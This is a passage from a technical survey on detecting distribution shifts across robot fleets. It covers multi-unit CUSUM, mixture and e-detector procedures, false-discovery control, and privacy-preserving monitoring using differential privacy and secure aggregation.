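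### One alarm for the whole fleet

The simplest way to monitor a fleet is to run a CUSUM on every unit and raise an alarm when any one of them does. If 1,000 independent units each have an average run length of 10,000 steps before a false alarm, the fleet produces a false alarm about every 10 steps. With one-minute steps, that is one every ten minutes, compared with about one a week for a single robot.

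For the fleet's run length to return to 10,000 steps, each unit needs a run length of 10 million. This adds ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 to each threshold, so detecting a shift of 0.5 takes about 55 more samples. That delay is reasonable if only one unit has shifted, and *Second-Order Asymptotic Optimality in Multisensor Sequential Change Detection* (Fellouris and Sokolov, 2014) cites proofs that the rule is close to optimal in that case. But if hundreds of units have shifted, the rule wastes most of the evidence because it never combines data from different units.

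Running one CUSUM on the summed log-likelihood ratios, as in the example of ten robots, has the opposite weakness. Each shifted unit adds I per step on average, but with normally distributed scores each unshifted unit subtracts I, so the total rises only if more than half the fleet has shifted. An aggregator could avoid this by running a separate CUSUM for every possible set of shifted units. Fellouris and Sokolov proved that the delay would then stay within a constant of the best possible, whichever set had shifted, but a fleet of 100 units has $2^{100}$ such sets.

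Yajun Mei proposed a rule in 2010 that takes much less computation. It runs a CUSUM on each unit and adds up the resulting values of W. Because W cannot fall below zero, unshifted units no longer cancel the evidence from shifted ones. The rule also works when units shift at different times, as they do when a fault spreads. However, the sum is noisy because an unshifted unit's W often rises a little above zero by chance. When one unit in 100 has shifted, the sum includes these fluctuations from the other 99.

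Xie and Siegmund (2013), in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, reduced this noise by assuming in advance that a fraction $p_0$ of the units will shift. For each possible starting time, they compute a z-score U from each unit's measurements since then, with negative values set to zero. The statistic is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln\left(1 - p_0 + p_0\, e^{U_k^2/2}\right)$$

and the aggregator takes its maximum over recent starting times. With $p_0$ = 0.1, a unit whose z-score is 1 contributes 0.06, where a plain sum of $U^2/2$ would count 0.5. A unit whose z-score is 4 contributes 5.7 out of 8. The formula therefore removes most of the weak evidence and keeps most of the strong.

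Liu and colleagues' sum-shrinkage approach does something similar with less communication. Each unit runs its own CUSUM and sends W only when W exceeds a cut-off c. In normal operation, at most a fraction $e^{-c}$ of the units send anything at a given step, which is 10% for a cut-off of 2.3 and 1% for a cut-off of 4.6.

The aggregator still needs a value for each silent unit. If that value is zero, a unit that barely crosses the cut-off of 4.6 adds about 4.6 to the total. If the value is the cut-off itself, only the excess above the cut-off matters, so the same unit adds almost nothing. The second choice, called soft thresholding, works much better when few units have shifted. With this cut-off and one shifted unit in 100, it took 25.2 samples to raise an alarm, compared with 39.8 when silent units counted as zero.

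The table gives average delays in samples, assuming 100 independent units, a shift of one standard deviation and a fleet-wide run length of about 5,000. The last two columns use soft thresholding.

| Units that have shifted | Any single CUSUM | Sum of CUSUMs | Mixture, $p_0$ = 0.1 | Shrinkage, up to 10% sending | Shrinkage, up to 1% sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.3 | 52.1 | 31.6 | 33.9 | 25.2 |
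| 3 | 16.3 | 21.8 | 14.2 | 15.4 | 13.8 |
| 5 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 10.4 | 11.2 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 12.4 | 8.7 | 6.7 | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| 30 | 10.2 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| 100 | 8.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 |

The mixture figures come from Xie and Siegmund and the others from Liu and colleagues. In Xie and Siegmund's simulation the sum of CUSUMs was about one sample slower than in the table, so small differences between the columns mean little. The mixture still does well when three or more units have shifted, and unlike the CUSUM rules it does not require the size of the shift to be specified. However, the aggregator must store a window of recent measurements from every unit (200 steps in the simulations), whereas a CUSUM needs only one stored number per unit. For a very large fleet, shrinkage with 1% of the units sending looks like the better choice. It is almost as fast as separate alarms when one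 unit has shifted, and about twice as fast when all of them have.

An engineer who can't guess the affected fraction can run two mixtures at once. As with the one-off tests, hedging this way sacrifices little performance. Xie and Siegmund tried it on 400 units with $p_0$ set to 0.02 and 0.33, raising an alarm when either mixture did. They compared the pair with a single mixture at 0.1, giving both a run length of about 10,000. When one unit shifted by 1.5 standard deviations, the pair took 17.8 samples and the single mixture took 23.3. When 160 units shifted by 0.2, the pair took 12.3 and the single mixture took 14.4.

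The sizes of the shifts can be a bigger problem than their number. Halme and Koivunen describe a lower bound for the case where each of K units may shift by its own unknown amount. The numerator ln γ becomes roughly

$$\ln\gamma + \frac{K}{2}\ln\ln\gamma$$

For 100 units and a run length of 1,000, the first term is 6.9 and the second is 97. In the worst case, uncertainty about the individual shifts therefore contributes far more than protection against false alarms. Procedures can avoid this worst case when the shifts have some structure. Mixtures do so when few units have shifted. When many have shifted slightly, pulling all the estimated shifts towards zero before using them helps, a technique called James–Stein estimation.

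### E-values and e-detectors

CUSUM requires $f_0$ and $f_1$, and engineers rarely know either. An *e-value* is a measure of evidence that does not always require them. It is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most one when nothing has changed. One example is the gambler's fortune in Luo and colleagues' recency monitor.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, adapted this idea to monitoring that never ends. An *e-detector* is a non-negative score M that starts at zero and satisfies

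$$E[M_\tau] \le E[\tau]$$

when nothing has changed, for every rule τ that decides when to stop using only the data so far. One construction uses gamblers who start at different times, like *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, but a new one arrives at every step with a full unit of money instead of a share. Let $L_t$ be the factor by which the bets at step t multiply everyone's money, chosen so that its expected value is at most one before a change. The gamblers' total fortune is

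$$M_t = (M_{t-1} + 1)\,L_t$$

If nothing has changed, the gamblers' expected total fortune after $t$ steps is at most $t$, the amount they brought. When $L_t$ is the likelihood ratio, this is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure of the 1960s. CUSUM corresponds to tracking only the largest fortune instead of the total.

Raising an alarm when the score M ≥ b guarantees an average run length of at least b. The score is at least b at the alarm time T, so b ≤ E[$M_T$] ≤ E[T].

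The factor $L_t$ doesn't have to be a likelihood ratio. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, use one that is 1.5 when a measurement is above zero and 0.5 when it is below. Its expected value is one for any distribution symmetric about zero, and because it depends only on the measurement's sign, extreme readings have no extra effect. Shin and colleagues assumed even less in their example, which tracks the points margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They assumed only that no margin exceeds 80 points and that the average margin before a change was −1 or worse. With a guaranteed run length of 1,000 games, the e-detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned to the team.

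E-detectors also limit early false alarms, which can be frequent even when the average run length is long. For example, a monitor that raises a false alarm at the first step half the time, and otherwise at step 19,999, has an average run length of 10,000. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, proves that an e-detector with threshold b raises a false alarm by step t with probability at most t/b. For b = 10,000, that is at most 1% in the first 100 steps. Ordinary procedures with similar average run lengths also differ in how often they raise early false alarms. When Dandapanthula and Ramdas tuned several of them to an average run length of about 1,000, the sum of CUSUMs raised a false alarm in the first 100 steps in 3.3% of runs, and Xie and Siegmund's mixture did so in about 9%.

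### Naming the units that have changed

An operator who wants to recall or repair robots needs a list of the ones that have changed. The usual standard for such a list is the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flagged robots that have not changed. If the list is empty, this share counts as zero.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas proved that this standard conflicts with the average run length. If a monitor's average run length is finite, its worst-case false discovery rate is one. Even if nothing ever changes, such a monitor is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, and an operator who waits for that alarm before reading the list will find only false discoveries. Increasing the average run length from 1,000 to a million delays the alarm, but every unit on the list will still be a false discovery.

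"Worst-case" here covers everything that might happen to the fleet and every rule for deciding when to read the list. The theorem doesn't imply that most lists are wrong, and the false discovery rate can still be low at times fixed in advance. But operators tend to look when an alarm goes off, and the rate can be much higher then. Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated 100 streams without any changes, using an older method that aims for a 5% false discovery rate at each fixed time. The rate was about 5% at steps 100, 200 and 400, but 91% at the first report within those 400 steps.

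One response is to give up the finite run length and use a monitor that might never raise a false alarm. The gamblers must then share one unit of money for all time, so later arrivals start with less. If the gambler who arrives at step j gets 1/(j(j + 1)), a change at step 1,000 can add up to 13.8 to the logarithm of the threshold, which means about 110 extra samples for a shift of 0.5.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas prefer to let the permitted error grow with time. Their measure, *error over patience*, divides the false discovery rate when the monitor is read by the expected time until then, and takes the worst case over all changes and all reading rules. If the measure is at most α, the false discovery rate is at most α times the expected monitoring time. For a 5% limit over 400 steps, an operator sets α = 0.05/400 = 0.000125. The conflict remains, because after 8,000 steps this guarantee permits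 a false discovery rate of 100%. Restarting the monitor every 400 steps renews the 5% limit, but in a fleet where nothing changes, up to one period in 20 could still produce a false list.

Their main procedure, e-d-BH, adapts the Benjamini–Hochberg method, a standard way to control false discoveries. Each of the K units keeps an e-detector. At each step the aggregator sorts the scores and finds the largest r for which the r-th highest score is at least

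$$\frac{K}{\alpha r}$$

It then flags the r units with the highest scores. With 100 units and α = 0.000125, a unit flagged alone needs a score of at least 800,000, but if ten units are flagged together, each needs only 80,000.

The guarantee follows from the threshold. Every flagged unit has $M \ge K/(\alpha r)$, which rearranges to $1/r \le \alpha M/K$. Adding this up over the falsely flagged units gives

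$$\frac{\text{false flags}}{r} \;\le\; \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{\text{unchanged units}} M$$

There are at most K unchanged units, and the expected score of each is at most the expected monitoring time, so the false discovery rate is at most α times that time. The argument allows the units to be dependent, but it requires each unit's bets to be fair given the past data of all the units. Dandapanthula and Ramdas give a simple case that breaks this condition, in which one stream repeats another's data a step later. Trucks driving into the same storm one after another might come close to this case.

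The simulations ran 100 independent streams for 400 steps, and some of the streams shifted by 0.5 standard deviations at step 101. The table compares e-d-BH with two simpler rules. e-d-Bonferroni uses a threshold of 800,000 for every stream, while the other rule uses 8,000 regardless of the number of streams. The delays are the average number of samples until the list contained 80% of the shifted streams.

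| Rule | Chance of any false alarm in 400 steps without changes | Delay, 10 shifted | Delay, 50 shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-d-BH | 3.1% | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| e-d-Bonferroni | 3.1% | 103.8 | 112.0 |
| Separate thresholds | 97% | 61.3 | 67.9 |

The delay formula explains most of the difference. e-d-BH needs scores of 20,000 to flag 40 of the 50 shifted streams, which takes about 79 samples (ln 20,000 divided by 0.125). The same calculation gives 109 samples for e-d-Bonferroni. In a simulation with event counts where half the streams changed, e-d-BH flagged about the same share of the changed streams by step 200 with 500 streams as with 20, while e-d-Bonferroni flagged a smaller share as the number of streams grew.

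When 50 streams shifted, e-d-BH issued its first list after about 29 samples, and that list named only two of them on average. An older method, adjusted to keep the same 5% limit whenever the list is read, took about 38 samples and named an average of 1.75. An operator who repaired the robots on the first list and then stopped looking would miss nearly all of the faulty ones.

Identifying which unit has changed is inherently slower than raising a global alarm. Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that, for independent streams, evidence from other units cannot replace evidence from the unit itself. As α becomes small, no procedure with their guarantee can have a worst-case delay much below ln(1/α)/I, however many other units have changed, but this limit does not apply to a global alarm. In another simulation, they tuned all the methods to a run length of about 1,000 and shifted 25 of 50 streams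 by 0.4 standard deviations. The sum of CUSUMs raised its alarm after 8.0 samples and the mixture after 9.1, while e-d-BH took 26.8 to flag anything. With only five shifted streams, the delays were 37.2, 33.9 and 43.6 respectively, so most of the advantage of a global alarm comes from shifts that affect many streams.

A fleet can run both kinds of monitor. The bound on e-d-BH holds for any rule that uses the fleet's past data to decide when to read the list, so the operator can read it when a global alarm goes off. After a dense shift, the list will often still be empty at that point. The operator could halt an update immediately and wait for the affected streams to appear on the list.

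### Fleets whose members come and go

Fleets gain and lose robots all the time, and a flagged robot usually goes out of service. Lee, Chen and Li (2025) designed the SHEREF procedure for this situation in *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks*. It divides each unit's Shiryaev–Roberts score by the time t since monitoring began, which turns the score into an e-value. It then applies the same sorting rule, with K as the largest number of units that can be active at once. The false discovery rate stays below α at every fixed time, even if the units' data depend on one another.

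Dividing by t makes the threshold for the original score rise over time. For 100 units and a 5% limit, it is 2,000t/r, which is lower than the e-d-BH threshold of 800,000/r until step 400 and higher afterwards. In Dandapanthula and Ramdas's simulation with 50 shifted streams, SHEREF accordingly named 80% of them after 68 samples, while e-d-BH took 77. But SHEREF's guarantee does not cover an operator who reads the list at the first alarm. When nothing changed, 5.9% of runs produced a false list within 400 steps, slightly over the 5% limit. The rising threshold also slows the detection of late changes. At step 40,000 it is 100 times as high as at step 400, which adds about 37 samples to the detection of a shift of 0.5.

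Lee and colleagues tested SHEREF on 100 active sensors over 30 steps, replacing each flagged sensor with a fresh one from a pool of 1,000. A common disturbance affected all the sensors, and each unchanged sensor had a 10% chance of changing at every step. With the false discovery rate limited to 10%, SHEREF flagged 795 sensors on average and its actual rate never exceeded 1.3%, so it is evidently very cautious. Two earlier methods flagged 648 and 415. A boosted version of SHEREF, which assumes that the sensors' noise is independent over time and positively related between sensors, flagged 901 with a false discovery rate of up to 8.1%. The changes were three standard deviations in size, so the experiment gives little evidence about weak shifts, where a fleet most needs pooling.

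The guarantee also requires that the choice of active units carry no information about what a unit is about to record beyond what is in the monitor's past data, which includes its own flags. A technician who withdraws a robot because its motor sounds wrong would break this condition if the monitor does not record sound. The procedure also requires the distribution of each unit's data before and after a change, and Lee and colleagues leave the case of unknown distributions to future work. Dandapanthula and Ramdas have already removed that requirement for fleets with fixed membership. They divide an e-detector's value at time t by t to get an e-value, which works for any e-detector, including one that uses only the signs of the measurements.

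## Measuring a shift without reading each unit's data (2006–2026)

The monitors described so far rely on truthful reports from individual units, and those reports can be sensitive. A home robot's drift score may jump when a family moves house, or when someone returns from hospital in a wheelchair. Two techniques let an operator monitor such a fleet while protecting individual reports. *Differential privacy* adds random noise that hides any one unit's contribution, and *secure aggregation* lets a server learn the sum of the units' reports without learning any single report. Both work well for detecting a shift that affects most of the fleet but poorly for detecting a fault in one robot. Frequent reporting also weakens the protection.

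### Where the noise goes

Dwork and colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006. Take a randomised procedure A that turns a dataset into an output, and two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

$$P[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[A(D') \in S]$$

With ε = 1, changing one record makes any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely. With ε = 10, the factor is 22,000. Analysts usually choose a value below 1 for simple statistics and often accept 10 in deep learning, according to *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (2025). A looser version of the definition adds a small δ to the right-hand side. For n records, δ has to be far below 1/n, because publishing one random person's full record satisfies the looser definition once δ exceeds 1/n.

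The meaning of ε also depends on what counts as a record. If each measurement is a record, a robot that contributes 100 measurements is guaranteed only 100ε for all of them together. Treating everything the robot sends as one record makes ε apply to its whole contribution, but requires much more noise. NIST, the US standards agency, finalised guidelines for evaluating vendors' privacy claims in 2025, partly because the field lacks standards.

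The technique has three forms, which differ in who adds the noise:

- **Central:** the units send true reports to a server, which adds noise to whatever it publishes. The units have to trust the server to keep the reports safe, which even large companies have failed to do. A bug at Google+ exposed the data of 52.5 million users in 2018.
- **Local:** each unit randomises its own report before sending it, so it doesn't have to trust anyone. Google has used this form in Chrome, and Apple has used it to study emoji.
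- **Distributed:** each unit adds a small share of the noise, and secure aggregation reveals only the total. The units have to trust that the server and too many of the other units are not working together.

### How a server can add up numbers it can't see

Suppose robot A must report 1 and robot B must report 0. They share a secret random number, say 37. A adds it and sends 38, B subtracts it and sends −37, and the server adds the two to get 1. In a real protocol, every pair of units shares a random number like this, called a mask, and the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, so each masked report looks completely random.

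The scheme breaks if B loses its connection, because A's mask then has nothing to cancel it. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) handles this with secret sharing, which lets the remaining units help the server remove the leftover masks. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such protocols, describes how a dishonest server could exploit this repair by pretending that B had dropped out, getting the others to reveal B's mask, and then reading B's report. To prevent the attack, each unit gets two masks, one for privacy and one for dropouts, and the server can ask for only one of them.

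A dishonest robot that sends 1,000 where it should send 0 or 1 would overwhelm the count, and the server could not identify which robot sent it. *Armadillo* (2025) adds checks on the inputs and aims to include as many honest, connected units in the sum as possible. Its parameters assume that at most 5% of the units are corrupt and at most 5% drop out. A range check cannot detect a robot that sends 1 when the correct value is 0.

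Secure aggregation hides individual reports, but the total can still reveal them. If the total for 100 robots is zero alarms, then no robot raised one. If the server obtains two totals that differ only in whether they include a certain robot, subtracting one from the other gives that robot's report. Protecting individual reports in these cases requires adding noise.

Working with sums also restricts how the server can combine evidence. Stouffer's method, Fisher's method and alarm counts already use sums. The smallest p-value and higher criticism do not, but each unit can send a row of zeros with a 1 in the bin that contains its p-value. Adding these rows gives a histogram, from which the server can approximate both.

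### The price of a private alarm rate

The oldest local method is *randomised response*, which Warner proposed in 1965 for embarrassing survey questions. Each respondent tosses a coin, answers truthfully on heads, and lets a second toss choose the answer on tails. Anyone who answers "yes" can then attribute it to the coin, but the surveyor can still estimate the overall rate because the coins' probabilities are known.

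Suppose each robot runs a local test with a 5% false-alarm rate and reports the result by randomised response with ε = 1. It sends the true bit with probability e/(1 + e) = 0.731 and the opposite bit otherwise. If the real alarm rate is p, the rate the server sees is

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{\varepsilon}} + p\,\tanh\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right) = 0.269 + 0.462\,p$$

At p = 5%, the server sees alarms from 29.2% of the robots. It recovers p by subtracting 0.269 and dividing by 0.462, and the division magnifies the sampling error:

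$$\text{standard error} = \frac{\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}}{\tanh(\varepsilon/2)}$$

For 10,000 robots, the standard error is 0.98 percentage points, compared with 0.22 without privacy. For 100 robots it is 9.8 points, so a doubling of the alarm rate from 5% to 10% would move the estimate by only half a standard error and be very hard to detect. Detecting the doubling 80% of the time with a test at the 5% significance level takes about 2,400 robots, compared with about 150 without privacy.

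A trusted server can report the number of alarms with far less noise. One robot can change the count by at most one, so the server can add noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, which has a standard deviation of 1.4 alarms for ε = 1. The amount of noise does not depend on the number of robots. In the distributed form, each robot adds a share of the noise, and the shares can add up to the same amount.

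| Form | Who sees a robot's true report | Standard error, 100 robots | Standard error, 10,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | Server | 2.2 points | 0.22 points |
| Central | Server | 2.6 points | 0.22 points |
| Distributed | Nobody | 2.6 points | 0.22 points |
| Local | Nobody | 9.8 points | 0.98 points |

For a fleet of 10,000 robots, protecting privacy barely reduces accuracy if the robots can use secure aggregation, so local differential privacy makes sense mainly where secure aggregation is impractical or isn't trusted.

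### A private sketch of a whole distribution

An alarm rate reveals a shift only if the local detectors respond to it. Cormode and Ting (2025), in *Federated Data Distribution Shift Estimation*, measure how far the fleet's data have moved as a whole. The data consist of discrete items, such as words or the objects that robots pick up, with old frequencies P and new frequencies Q. The total variation distance is

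$$D_{TV}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

It is 0 when the two frequency distributions are identical and 1 when they have no items in common. In Cormode and Ting's music example, an artist whose share of listening rises from 3% to 5% contributes 0.01.

The server could collect the frequencies of a short list of items through secure aggregation. When the list has a million items, each unit instead sends a *sketch*, a small table of numbers that compresses its data. Sketches are linear, so adding two units' sketches gives the sketch of their combined data, and subtracting last month's total from this month's gives a sketch of the change. If $x_i$ is half the difference in item i's frequency, the distance is the sum of all the $|x_i|$, which the server has to estimate without recovering every item.

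The method samples items according to how much they contribute to the distance. A hash function assigns each item a number $u_i$ between 0 and 1, the same on every unit, and the sketch records $x_i/u_i$. The absolute value of this ratio exceeds a threshold τ with probability $|x_i|/\tau$, so items whose frequencies have changed a lot are more likely to exceed it. The expected number of items above the threshold is the distance divided by τ, so the first estimator counts those items and multiplies by τ.

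One such count is very noisy, so the method in effect averages k counts, each made with fresh hash numbers. The second estimator uses ranks instead. Across the k repetitions, about k/2 of the recorded values should exceed twice the distance, so half of the value ranked k/2 estimates the distance. Running thousands of repetitions for every item would be slow, so Cormode and Ting draw the smallest of an item's k hash numbers directly and simulate the others later, which makes the time per item independent of k. With k = 10,000, a sketch takes 160 kilobytes.

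To protect privacy, each unit adds noise to its item counts, drops those that are still small, and builds the sketch from the rest. Cormode and Ting tested this on ten pairs of distributions from tweets, film reviews, handwritten characters and photographs of celebrities, with ε = 3 and local noise. The true distances ranged from 0.038 to 0.525. The rank estimator was off by 0.001 to 0.013 and the counting estimator by 0.004 to 0.016, while an older sketch was off by 0.063 to 0.426. The rank estimator was more accurate than the counting estimator in seven of the ten cases and less accurate in two. Processing took between 0.06 and 4.3 seconds.

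The noise matters much more when there is little data. In a test on tweets, it could hide the shift at 100,000 words. With a million words, the error was nearly as large as the distance, and with ten million it was about a tenth of the distance.

The privacy guarantee is also weaker than ε = 3 suggests, because it protects only a single occurrence of a single item. A robot that handled 100 objects would have a combined guarantee of only ε = 300, which gives no meaningful protection. The operator also has to set the alarm threshold from the distances between ordinary periods, because even an accurate distance is usually above zero when nothing has changed. With 1,000 equally common items and 10,000 observations in each period, the expected distance without any change is about 0.18.

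### How small a shift a private test can detect

Cai, Chakraborty and Vuursteen (2024), in *Federated Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing with Differential Privacy Constraints*, study a setting where each of m units has n noisy observations of an unknown curve, which could be the departure of a robot's score from normal over the hours of a day. Each unit sends one private message to a server, which decides whether the curve is zero everywhere. The paper derives the smallest departure from zero that any such test can reliably detect, up to logarithmic factors, and gives tests that reach this limit.

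The limit takes six different forms, depending on ε, the noise, the smoothness of the curve and how the data are spread over the units. When one trusted server holds all N observations, privacy costs almost nothing as long as ε is above about $1/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.01 for 10,000 observations. When each unit holds one observation and randomises it locally, privacy has a marked cost whenever ε is below about 1. Between these extremes, a fixed amount of data is worth less when it is spread over more units. Under the strictest privacy, the square of the smallest detectable departure is proportional to

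$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m\,n^2\,\varepsilon^2}$$

so doubling the data on each robot helps as much as quadrupling the number of robots. A robot that waits until it has more data before reporting makes better use of its privacy budget, at the price of a later alarm.

The best message also depends on ε. When privacy is strict, each unit should compute its own best private test statistic, and the server should average the results, much as Stouffer's method does. When privacy is looser, the units should send noisy, compressed versions of their data. Sharing a random seed helps here because all the units can then apply the same random rotation to their data before compressing them, which makes their messages easier to combine. The seed can be public because the noise that protects each unit comes from a separate, private source.

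For 10,000 units with one observation each, noise of standard deviation 1, ε = 1 and a moderately smooth curve (s = 1 in the paper's notation), the formulas give a smallest detectable departure of 1.9 times the non-private limit with a shared seed and 2.9 times without one. These ratios are rough because the formulas leave out constants and logarithms. Cai and colleagues recommend a shared seed wherever the units can't exchange several rounds of messages. A seed is easy to distribute, so a fleet has no good reason to go without one.

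Yadav, Cadir and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Private Parametric Methods for Change-Point Detection*, study a related problem, which is to find when a change happened in a recorded sequence whose items were each randomised separately. The data's distributions before and after the change are known. For a given reliability, privacy widens the margin of error around the estimated time by a factor of order

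$$\frac{1}{\tanh^2(\varepsilon/2)}$$

This is 1.2 for ε = 3, 4.7 for ε = 1 and 400 for ε = 0.1, up to constants that depend on the two distributions.

Yadav and colleagues also work out what each report should contain. When ε is small enough, the best mechanism divides the possible values into two sets by likelihood ratio and applies randomised response to the resulting bit. When ε is large, randomising over all the values that have different likelihood ratios works better. Simulations with 2,000 observations and a change halfway through showed the same pattern.

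For a small rise in a normally distributed score, the two-way split is almost the same as the median bit from the earlier comparison of counting rules. Local privacy strengthens the case for reporting that bit, or another common event, instead of a rare one. In the fleet of 100 robots whose z-scores had all moved by 0.3, the count of median bits rose by 2.4 standard deviations and the count of 5% alarms by 1.8. After randomised response with ε = 1, the rises are 1.1 and 0.4. The coin tosses add a lot of variation to the count of a rare event, but little to the count of a bit that is 1 half the time, because that count already varies about as much as it can.

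*Locally private online change point detection* (Berrett and Yu, 2021) presents locally private procedures for deciding when a live monitor should raise an alarm. The procedures control the probability of a false alarm, and their detection delay grows at the best possible rate. They detect changes in the average outcome for a given input, so they can catch a concept shift if the units can observe outcomes.

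### The rare unit disappears

Differential privacy protects a robot by making its data nearly irrelevant to the output, which is a serious obstacle when the aim is to find one faulty robot. The definition itself gives the limit. Let D be a normal fleet, let D′ be the same fleet with one shifted robot, and let S be the event that the monitor raises an alarm. If a record is everything a robot sends, then

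$$P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{one robot has shifted}) \le e^{\varepsilon} \times P(\text{false alarm})$$

With ε = 1 and a 5% false-alarm rate, the monitor detects the faulty robot at most 13.6% of the time, however badly it has failed. Without privacy, a test using the smallest p-value detected one robot shifted by five standard deviations 96% of the time. Identifying which robot is faulty is even harder. At a false-alarm rate of 0.0005 per robot, the detection rate is at most 0.14%.

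This limit loosens quickly as more robots shift. With k shifted robots the factor becomes $e^{k\varepsilon}$, which allows a detection rate of 37% for two robots and hardly restricts the monitor for three. That applies to a trusted server, though. In the local form, the smallest detectable group grows with the square root of the fleet. Joseph, Ullman and colleagues (2018), in *Local Differential Privacy for Evolving Data*, give a guarantee that requires each group of similar units to have more than

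$$\sqrt{n}\,\left(2.12 + \frac{5.66}{\varepsilon}\right)\left(\ln\frac{12\,m\,T}{\delta}\right)^{1/2}$$

members, where n is now the number of units, m the number of groups, T the number of reporting periods and δ the probability of failure. For 10 groups, 100 periods, ε = 1 and a 5% probability of failure, that means about 2,700 units out of 10,000, or 27,000 out of a million. In a fleet of 100 the guarantee never applies, because the required group would be larger than the fleet.

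Individual local reports are no more useful for finding faults. In the randomised-response example, only one in eight alarms that reach the server is genuine.

One response is to protect unusual records less than ordinary ones. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* describes a variant called sensitive privacy that does this for outlier detection, where the standard definition makes useful accuracy essentially impossible. Weaker protection for unusual records may be acceptable for warehouse arms, but it is much harder to justify for home robots, because the unusual household may have the most to hide.

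Another response is to trust the server. Sáinz-Pardo Díaz and López García (2026), in *Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Workflow*, consider hospitals that train a shared model without exchanging patient records. The server compares the model weights each hospital sends, looks for a hospital whose weights differ from the rest, and adds noise only when it combines the weights. This keeps the evidence about individual hospitals intact, but an attacker who intercepts the weights may reconstruct private data from them. Federated clustering, which groups units with similar data, often relies on the same kind of access.

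A third option keeps the final decision on the robot. The e-d-BH procedure needs only the number of scores above each possible threshold, and secure aggregation can supply those counts. The server could broadcast the resulting threshold, and each robot could compare its score with that threshold and call for maintenance if necessary. The server would then have the number of flagged robots but not their identities. The exact counts would still reveal a little information, and adding noise to them would weaken the guarantee on false discoveries.

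### Every report spends some of the budget

Monitoring requires repeated reports, and their privacy losses add up. A robot that reports once a day with ε = 0.1 reaches a total ε of 36.5 after a year. A tighter calculation, which allows a one-in-a-million chance that the guarantee fails, reduces this to 13.9. Keeping the year's total at 1 by simple addition would limit each daily report to ε = 0.0027. The alarm rate estimated from 10,000 robots would then have a standard error of 365 percentage points, which is too large for the estimate to be useful.

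Joseph and colleagues observed in 2018 that companies were repeating methods designed for a single use. They cite an analysis by Tang and colleagues, who found that ε, the bound on privacy loss, could become unreasonably large within a short time in Apple's system. Apple and Google did also take steps to make reports hard to link. Google's RAPPOR system had devices remember their randomised answers and reuse them. *Frequency Estimation of Evolving Data Under Local Differential Privacy* (2022) explains that this protects a value that rarely changes, but that for other values the privacy loss grows with the number of changes. Reusing answers therefore helps drift monitors least, because their purpose is to record changes.

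A trusted server can avoid paying for every look. Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Sequential Change Detection with Differential Privacy*, add Laplace noise to the CUSUM statistic at each step and to the alarm threshold once, and release only the time of the alarm. One value of ε then covers the whole run up to the alarm. The noise has scale 2Δ/ε, where Δ is the largest difference that replacing one observation can make to the log-likelihood ratio. With threshold b, the average run length is at least

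$$\frac{e^{hb-2}}{4(b+1)^2}, \qquad h = \min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\Delta},\, 1\right)$$

If the observations are single alarm bits and the change doubles their rate from 5% to 10%, then Δ is 0.75, and with ε = 1 the value of h is 0.67. For very long run lengths, the threshold and the delay are then about 1.5 times what they would be without privacy. This leading-order increase disappears when ε is at least 1.5. However, the bound is conservative. To guarantee a run length of 1,000, it requires a threshold of 16 even when h = 1, compared with 6.9 for ordinary CUSUM, so an operator would do better to tune the threshold by simulation. The privacy guarantee also applies to each observation separately, so a robot that contributes 30 observations has a total ε 30 times as large.

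Joseph and colleagues point out that this kind of noisy comparison with a threshold has no equivalent in the local form, so they have the units vote instead. After each period, every unit compares its recent average with its average at the last fleet-wide update and sends a randomised vote on whether the fleet's estimate is out of date. The server collects new estimates only if enough units vote for an update. Units with a large change vote in every period, while those with a small change vote in only a few, so a slight drift does not use up every unit's privacy budget.

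The loss of privacy or accuracy then depends on the number of real changes. For a fleet whose units all behave alike, the method can follow fewer than about $\varepsilon a \sqrt{n}$ changes while keeping the error below $a$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 10,000 units, $\varepsilon = 1$ and an error of 5 percentage points, the limit is about five changes, and each unit needs about 400 observations per period. This might suit a fleet that gets a few software updates a year, but it would not suit delivery robots that face new weather every week.

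### When the date of a shift is the secret

Most of these methods treat each unit's data as private and the fleet-wide shift as public, but competing manufacturers can have reason to keep the shift secret too. Brunner and Montuoro (2024), in *Data Distribution Shifts in (Industrial) Federated Learning as a Privacy Issue*, describe a supplier whose customers jointly train a model that predicts defective components. Each customer trains a model on its own data, and the supplier averages these models and sends the result back. When one customer starts making a new component, its defect rate changes. A competitor that noticed the change could time its own launch accordingly.

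The competitor needs only the shared model that every customer receives. It subtracts its own contribution from the average and checks how much the remainder changes from one round to the next. It can compare the model's weights, the model's responses to a fixed set of inputs, or the approximate gradients (the differences between successive sets of weights).

Brunner and Montuoro simulated this with handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and census records. In one experiment, a customer's share of even digits rose from about half to 70%. The ordinary validation loss did not reveal the change, but the gradients jumped visibly, even when only three of ten customers had shifted. The best signal varied between datasets, and a larger jump did not reliably mean a larger shift. Each result averages only three runs. The attack weakens as more customers dilute the change, and Brunner and Montuoro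 accept that it would not work with thousands.

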